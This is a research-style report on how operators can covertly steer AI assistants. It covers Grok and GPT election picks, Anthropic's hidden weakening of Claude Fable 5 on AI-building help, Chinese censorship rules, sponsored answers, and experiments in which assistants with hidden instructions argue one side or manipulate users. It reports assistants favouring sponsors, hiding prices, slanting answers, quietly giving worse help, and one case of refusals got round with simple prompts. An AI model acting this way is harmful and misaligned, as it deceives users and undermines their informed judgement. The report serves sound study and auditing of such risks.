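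| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other or unclear | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Headlines reported that GPT chose Democrats 97% of the time and Grok chose Republicans 92% of the time. Those figures exclude refusals and answers that chose other candidates. Counting all answers, the shares are 75% and 66%.

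Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports one possible cause. Every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens, or roughly 900 words, that the researchers had not written and could not see. Parikh called them potentially "hidden instructions", but they may only be directions for using the search tool.

The researchers also turned off web search and gave the models the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. In an earlier sample of 30 races, GPT still chose the Democrat in 24. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference comes from its training and Grok's from what it searches for. This is plausible for GPT but less certain for Grok, because the test changed two things at once, as 林 notes, and a refusal does not show that a model has no preference.

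OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and a prompt that explicitly required a recommendation, whereas ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. The ordinary Grok app also declined, though Parikh later got around both refusals with simple prompts. Musk gave more than $445 million to support Republicans in these elections, but no evidence connects the money to Grok's answers. The study found two strong and opposite preferences, but did not find that anyone had chosen them.

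### Deliberately weaker answers from Claude

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in one paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document that Claude would give less effective help with building advanced AI models, and that this would not be visible to users. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company wanted to avoid helping competitors who ignored its terms of service.

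The launch announcement had listed three other restricted subjects, including cybersecurity, with a promise to notify users whenever those restrictions applied, but it left out the fourth. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests a technical reason for the secrecy, which is that people trying to get around a restriction learn much less from a quietly weakened answer than from a visible refusal. But the secrecy also prevents legitimate users from reporting that the system has restricted them by mistake.

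After a day of protest, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. One commenter on the essay was then checking the mathematics in a research paper when a request was passed to a weaker model. According to the commenter, the work was so good that they knew about the switch only from the notice.

This limited the quality of Claude's help, and there is no sign that Claude gave anyone false information about the world. Still, an operator had arranged for some users to receive worse answers than they had reason to expect, to serve its own policy.

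### Assistants built under Chinese content rules

Chinese law requires operators to steer answers. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid false information, as well as content that incites subversion of state power or harms the country's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

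A 2024 technical standard describes how companies can test for compliance. A company prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. These include questions about China's political system and history, so a model cannot pass by refusing all political questions.

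Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics for their paper *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), published in the peer-reviewed journal *PNAS Nexus*. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate than those of the American models.

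This may be partly because the models were trained on text from the Chinese internet, which was already censored. But the gap between Chinese and American models was larger than the gap between questions asked in Chinese and in English, which suggests that developers' choices also mattered. Individual errors are harder to explain. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The developer may have suppressed the right answer, or the model may have hallucinated because its training text hardly mentioned him, but the user ends up with the same false belief in both cases.

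Several of the models were old by the time the study appeared, so the percentages may not describe current models. When a model refuses to answer, users at least know that they need another source, but they get no such signal when an answer leaves out a massacre or a prisoner. Users in China may also find that independent sources are blocked.

### Advertising in assistants

Advertising gives operators a commercial reason to steer answers. By 2026, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode all carried ads. OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults using the free version or the cheapest subscription. That month Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads. Perplexity, which had sold sponsored follow-up questions since 2024, was also giving up advertising that month because it feared losing users' trust.

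OpenAI puts its ads in a labelled box below the answer. It has promised that ads do not influence answers, that advertisers do not see conversations, and that no ads will appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. Google marks its ads as sponsored and can place them above, below or inside an AI Overview. An ad inside the overview is closer to the text people read for facts.

Ad labels separate the advertiser's words from the assistant's, but they don't show whether the company running the assistant has softened its answers about a major advertiser, which it could do without anyone paying for a particular sentence. Researchers could test for this by comparing answers about the same product before and after its maker began buying ads, with products from makers that never advertised as a control.

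In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Addison Wu, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues gave models operator instructions that set a sponsor's interests against the user's. Most of the models favoured the sponsor in at least some situations. In 83% of trials, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase with sponsored options in 94%, and Qwen 3 Next hid prices unfavourable to the sponsor in 24%.

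These are some of the most striking results, not averages, and the sponsors were imaginary. The experiment shows that a company could use such instructions to steer its assistant without retraining the model, and that the model's training would often not stop it. It does not show that any company does this.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for their models' conduct. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. Anthropic's constitution rules out hidden agendas and false impressions created by technically true statements. It also says Claude should protect users' independent thinking, and that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

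The two documents differ more on what a business may order. In the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a developer could override the rule against misleading users with explicit instructions, within limits set by other rules. Under Anthropic's constitution, a business may restrict the subjects Claude discusses, give it another name or change its usual political even-handedness, but may not have it deceive users in ways that damage their interests.

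Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that the company's interests should receive no special weight in Claude's advice, apart from the harm that Claude's conduct could cause the company. It also calls it dishonest to deliver a watered-down result while pretending otherwise. Five months after publishing the document, Anthropic arranged something close to this for Fable 5. It did so through separate safeguards, so Claude may not have broken the rule, but Anthropic plainly broke its spirit.

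OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested their models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT "shouldn’t have political bias in any direction" and estimates that fewer than 0.01% of its answers showed signs of it. In November 2025, Anthropic gave models matched pairs of requests from opposite political sides, and rated Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed on 95% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96% and GPT-5 on 89%.

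The figures are not comparable because OpenAI's covers all ChatGPT traffic, most of which is unrelated to politics. Both companies also used their own models as graders. Grok scored high a few months after the *New York Times* found that xAI's prompts had pushed the chatbot's answers to the right. A model can treat matched requests evenly and still give slanted answers to a direct question.

More importantly, these tests measure what a model does when nobody has told it to slant its answers. Models often comply when researchers tell them to mislead. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, hidden instructions made GPT-4o argue for wrong answers, and newer models behaved much the same way in the advertising experiment. The published rules are therefore better evidence of what the companies intend than of what a determined operator could do.

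### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four things are true:

- the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour;
- it does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
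- they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken; and
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a slanted answer about a politician or a phone would rarely meet all four conditions. A regulator would have to identify the decision that the answer changed and then show significant harm. An operator that slightly influences millions of people may not cause provable harm to any of them.

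The Act's transparency duties, in Article 50, began to apply in August 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to give systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. These duties do not require companies to show users the system prompt, so someone who knows ChatGPT is an AI may still not know whose instructions it is following.

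An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 requires the AI models that US federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into the models' answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can comply partly by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. The White House budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025.

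The order does not cover the assistants that the public uses, though a company may prefer to build one model for both government and public use. It also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "ideological dogmas" that models must not favour, so the government has partly defined the neutrality it demands. Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that Democrats feared the order would tilt AI to the right.

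Liability for false statements is better established because of *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

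The chatbot's reply included a link to the page with the correct policy, so Moffatt could have found the error with one click. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Courts have been much stricter with lawyers who filed documents with citations invented by AI. Blanchard and colleagues note that judges treated those cases as failures of professional verification and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse.

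The decision does not bind other courts, and it is hard to apply to steering. Moffatt could point to a false statement, his reasonable reliance on it and a financial loss. A user whose assistant emphasised the strengths of one candidate or omitted a rival's product would have trouble proving any of the three.

### What outsiders can detect

A published prompt shows an operator's written instructions if the published version is complete. In July 2025, xAI's published prompt was incomplete. Willison suggested that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use, because updating the files by hand had failed.

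Even a complete prompt doesn't show how a model was trained or otherwise changed internally. Anthropic demonstrated this publicly in 2024 with a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic had amplified the internal values that represented the bridge, so there was no instruction to read. An operator could try to do the same with a product or a political idea.

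Outsiders can still compare answers. The *New York Times* attributed Grok's shift to its prompts by running the model with and without them. Where that is impossible, researchers can ask the same questions repeatedly and look for changes. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes a project that did this during the 2024 American election and found that the traits models associated with the candidates shifted over time. This method can show that answers changed but not why, and it misses a slant that was there from the start. Comparing models from different countries or companies, as Pan and Xu did, can expose such a slant, unless all the models share it.

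Users noticed Grok's remarks about South Africa within hours because they were blatant and appeared in public. Selective emphasis is much harder to see in a single answer. In Convovo's test, GPT more often searched for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Researchers saw the pattern only when they compared more than 2,800 answers.

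Most known cases of steering came to light through clumsiness or disclosure, so they are a poor guide to how common steering is. Even a test of 1,000 ordinary requests would probably have missed Anthropic's limit on Fable 5, which critics learned of because Anthropic had written it down.

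## Experiments on whether an assistant can covertly change beliefs

The Grok incidents show that an operator can change what an assistant tells people, but not whether this changed anyone's beliefs. To test that, researchers have to give some people a slanted assistant and similar people an ordinary one, then compare the two groups' beliefs. The results so far depend heavily on whether people were already discussing the subject when the assistant argued its side.

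### Biased search rankings and writing suggestions

The debate began with search engines. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that placing pages favourable to one candidate at the top of search results changed how undecided people said they would vote. According to a later replication, *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, the shift reached 80% in some demographic groups. This is the highest figure rather than the average, and it measures relative change. If a candidate's support rose from 40 people in 100 before searching to 72 afterwards, the shift would be 80%.

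In one of the experiments, only 8.6% of participants recognised the bias, and those who did shifted further than the rest. Recognising it may not have caused the larger shift, since people who read the pages closely would be more likely both to notice the bias and to absorb the arguments.

Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to an AI assistant in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, where answers came from a box above the search results or from a voice assistant. The 1,736 American participants read about two candidates for prime minister of Australia, a contest the researchers chose because Americans would be undecided. Voters in their own country's election know more and hear from both sides, so these experiments probably overstate how much a search company could change a national vote. They may be a better guide to subjects on which people start with no opinion, including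 many factual questions.

An assistant can also influence people by helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3 about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing and could accept them word by word.

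The researchers gave GPT-3 a hidden instruction to argue either that social media was good or that it was bad. GPT-3 tended to follow writers who strongly argued the opposite, so the researchers also inserted a hidden reminder just before each writer's latest sentence. GPT-3's suggestions affected both the posts and the opinions people gave in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that such shifts often happen without users noticing the model's influence.

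### How persuasive open argument has become

Researchers have also measured how much an AI can change opinions simply by arguing its case. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with models told to persuade them. The models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the user added less than half a point on average.

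*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with elite debaters, including four world champions. In text conversations, the debaters moved strangers' opinions by 8.3 points and the AI models moved them by 12.9. The debaters had chosen the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produced. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since received extra coaching.

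Asking a model for more facts can make it less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors did not seem to help it persuade people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An operator therefore does not need to lie to persuade people, but one that cares only about persuasion has little reason to correct the errors.

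In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Without a length limit, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which works out to a claim about every 23 seconds, too fast for listeners to verify them.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had also agreed to have a long conversation about politics for pay, and few people have such conversations with an assistant in ordinary life.

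### Eight weeks of hidden arguments about a basic income

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the best test of stealth persuasion in ordinary use, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own assistant, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants could import a summary of their preferences from an assistant they already used. They spent four weeks getting used to the new one and were paid for weekly tasks such as planning a trip.

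The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone.
- 1,106 had the ordinary assistant.
- 632 had the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, followed by one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

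The assistant had hidden instructions to watch for conversations that already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty. It could then add one or two sentences supporting its side, at most once per conversation. If no opportunity arose, it was to leave the subject alone. Every participant received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. But after five weeks, only about a third of the first group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page.

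By the end, 60% of the group had seen the assistant mention basic income at least once, but only 44% had a conversation in which it clearly argued its assigned side. Assistants assigned to oppose the policy, for example, often began by acknowledging its benefits.

The table compares the two kinds of persuasion, each measured against people who had received neither:

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
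|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for paying adults $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point* | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in the feeling that the assistant was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

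\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

After the open conversation, a typical person was closer to the assistant's side than about 64% of the comparison group. After eight weeks of hidden arguments, the figure was about 51%, where 50% would mean no effect. The 0.034 result is also borderline, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.069.

People who received the hidden arguments rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company that tried this could drive users away. That is possible, but these people trusted the assistant about as much as the others did and did not clearly use it less. Openly disagreeing with users may reduce their trust more. In a small experiment with 83 people, reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang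 and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot that always disagreed with users changed more opinions but tended to lose their trust.

### Why the hidden arguments had so little effect

The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, so many people never received the argument. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on those who did. The hidden instructions increased the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the calculation is roughly

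0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, so lack of exposure cannot be the whole explanation.

The arguments were also very short. If AI persuades mainly by providing a lot of information, an assistant that makes only a passing remark loses most of its advantage. A longer remark would be easier to notice.

People may also have forgotten what they read. Among those who had a conversation with an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. But these people were not a random group, and might have been easier to persuade than the others.

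Repetition could in principle make up for short arguments. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* argues that a series of similarly biased exposures shifts opinions by increasing amounts. The weekly surveys in the basic income experiment showed no such increase. But the average person in the first group had only about 1.2 conversations containing the intended argument in eight weeks, so the experiment barely tested repetition.

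These results suggest that an operator would have trouble covertly changing many people's minds about any one political issue. Most issues come up even less often than the economy does. On the experimental platform, immigration accounted for 0.3% of conversations and abortion for 0.04%. An operator could have the assistant raise an issue in unrelated conversations, but people noticed Grok's remarks about South Africa because they were off topic.

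A determined operator could probably persuade people somewhat more effectively than Velez and colleagues did. The researchers used only a system prompt and deliberately kept it restrained, while a company could also train its model to persuade. Participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them wary. But the researchers also made persuasion easier by paying people to keep talking to the assistant and choosing an issue on which views should be easy to change.

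### When users bring up the subject themselves

When a user asks about a subject, the assistant does not have to wait for a chance to bring it up. Velez and colleagues ran a side test before their main experiment that resembles this situation more closely. They gave some participants an assistant that argued that social media benefits mental health, and gave others one that presented both sides. They then paid all of these participants to discuss social media with their assigned assistant.

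The slanted assistant had hidden instructions to word its web searches to find evidence of benefits, to cite the sources it found, and not to volunteer any harms. A user who followed the links could therefore have found real pages that supported a one-sided answer.

The slanted assistant shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income. The shift was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared after nine weeks. The researchers had not registered this side test in advance, and they compared the slanted assistant with a balanced one rather than one with no instructions on the subject.

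For factual questions, the side test is probably the better guide. A person with a factual question chooses the subject and expects a full answer, so an operator can, without arousing suspicion, use the volume of information that makes AI persuasive. Velez and colleagues regard the side test as closer to open persuasion because they told people what to discuss, but the assistant still concealed its purpose. A paid discussion may, however, be longer than an ordinary question and answer.

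The main experiment also measured an attitude to a policy, whether the government should pay everyone a basic income, which no source can settle. One item in the side test, the statement that scientists agree social media is harmful for mental health, was closer to a checkable fact. The slanted assistant lowered agreement with that statement by 0.19 standard deviations, and agreement was still about 0.10 lower eight weeks later. Opinion on banning social media for children under 16 hardly changed. This is only one item out of five, but it suggests that beliefs about evidence may be easier to change than views on policy.

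Misleading users about a fact is riskier for an operator than shifting their attitudes, because a user can check the claim and a journalist can publish the correction. But people often have no earlier opinion about a fact that would make them resist a wrong answer, so an experiment on a policy they already have views about could understate how easily an operator could mislead them about a fact.

The side test still does not imply a large change in public opinion. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's users ask about a subject, and that slanted answers shift their beliefs by 0.168 standard deviations. The average shift across all users would be

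0.05 × 0.168 ≈ 0.008 standard deviations

which is about a quarter of the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income. For a factual question, though, the average can be misleading. People who ask whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol are often about to take it, so a slanted answer could do serious harm without any visible change in what the public believes.

A very small average effect could matter if enough people use the same assistant. One percentage point of a billion users is 10 million people, and Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect of the size they found could matter in a close election. But the effect they estimated for the $1,500 payment could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended direction.

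Their assistant also argued against whatever each person already believed. An operator with a political aim would push everyone the same way, and many would already agree. Rival operators might push in opposite directions and partly offset each other's effects.

### Everyday advice with a hidden purpose

Users also raise the subject themselves when they ask for practical advice. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. Some assistants had a harmful hidden purpose, such as promoting risky investments, some had one meant to benefit the user, and some had none. Before and after the conversation, participants gave a rating from 0 to 100 to a related statement, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even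 when the risk is high.

Ratings changed by about 16 points on average. This average counts movement in either direction and includes people whose assistant had no hidden purpose, so it does not measure the effect of manipulation. The reported statistics imply a net movement of about 3 points, though assistants with different purposes may have moved ratings in opposite directions.

Better evidence of manipulation is that people had roughly double the odds of moving towards the harmful belief when the assistant had a harmful purpose. Doubling the odds would raise a one-in-three chance to one in two. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only straight after the conversation, so the change may not have lasted.

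They also tested whether software could identify which conversations had changed people's minds. They applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, and almost none of the scores was related to how far beliefs had moved. The only clear exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of just 0.14. An auditor who searched transcripts for flattery or scare tactics could therefore miss the most influential conversations.

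This finding concerns automated detectors, so it does not show that people who notice manipulation are just as easily influenced. The comparison also put the detectors at a disadvantage because it used the size of each change regardless of direction. Someone who saw through the assistant and moved 20 points away from its goal counted the same as someone who moved 20 points towards it.

### An interface that exposes manipulation

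In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling people about manipulation protects them from it. Their 488 American participants asked for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden purpose. About half saw a notice after the assistant's third reply, warning that the assistant could be manipulative. The interface then tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open a tagged reply to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the purpose it might serve.

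People without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the assistant's goal, while those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. People with the interface also trusted the assistant's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.0 among those without it. The interface's warnings pointed to particular passages and gave a reason to doubt them, unlike a standard notice that AI can make mistakes.

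The interface may have blocked more than 78% of the manipulation. Smith and colleagues offered people topics on which their first belief and confidence ratings had been low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise on their own when people answer again. If that accounted for 3 points of the rise in each group, the interface would have cut the assistant's own influence from about 12 points to almost nothing.

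Few people responded to the warnings by asking for evidence. Of the 1,927 messages sent by the group with the interface, 21 (1.1%) asked for sources or proof. People more often questioned the assistant's reasoning or said that the advice did not suit them. About 40% of the messages showed no resistance.

The largest obstacle to using such an interface outside an experiment is that it relied on the assistant's own plans to identify manipulation. Before each reply, the assistant wrote a plan choosing a tactic and a purpose, and the interface displayed information from that plan. An operator that wanted to steer its users would have no reason to share these plans. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all.

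Every assistant in the experiment was manipulative, so greater suspicion was always the right response. A tool working from the text alone would sometimes flag honest advice, and people might then reject correct answers. Researchers would have to test the tool on honest assistants as well to find out whether it improved discernment.
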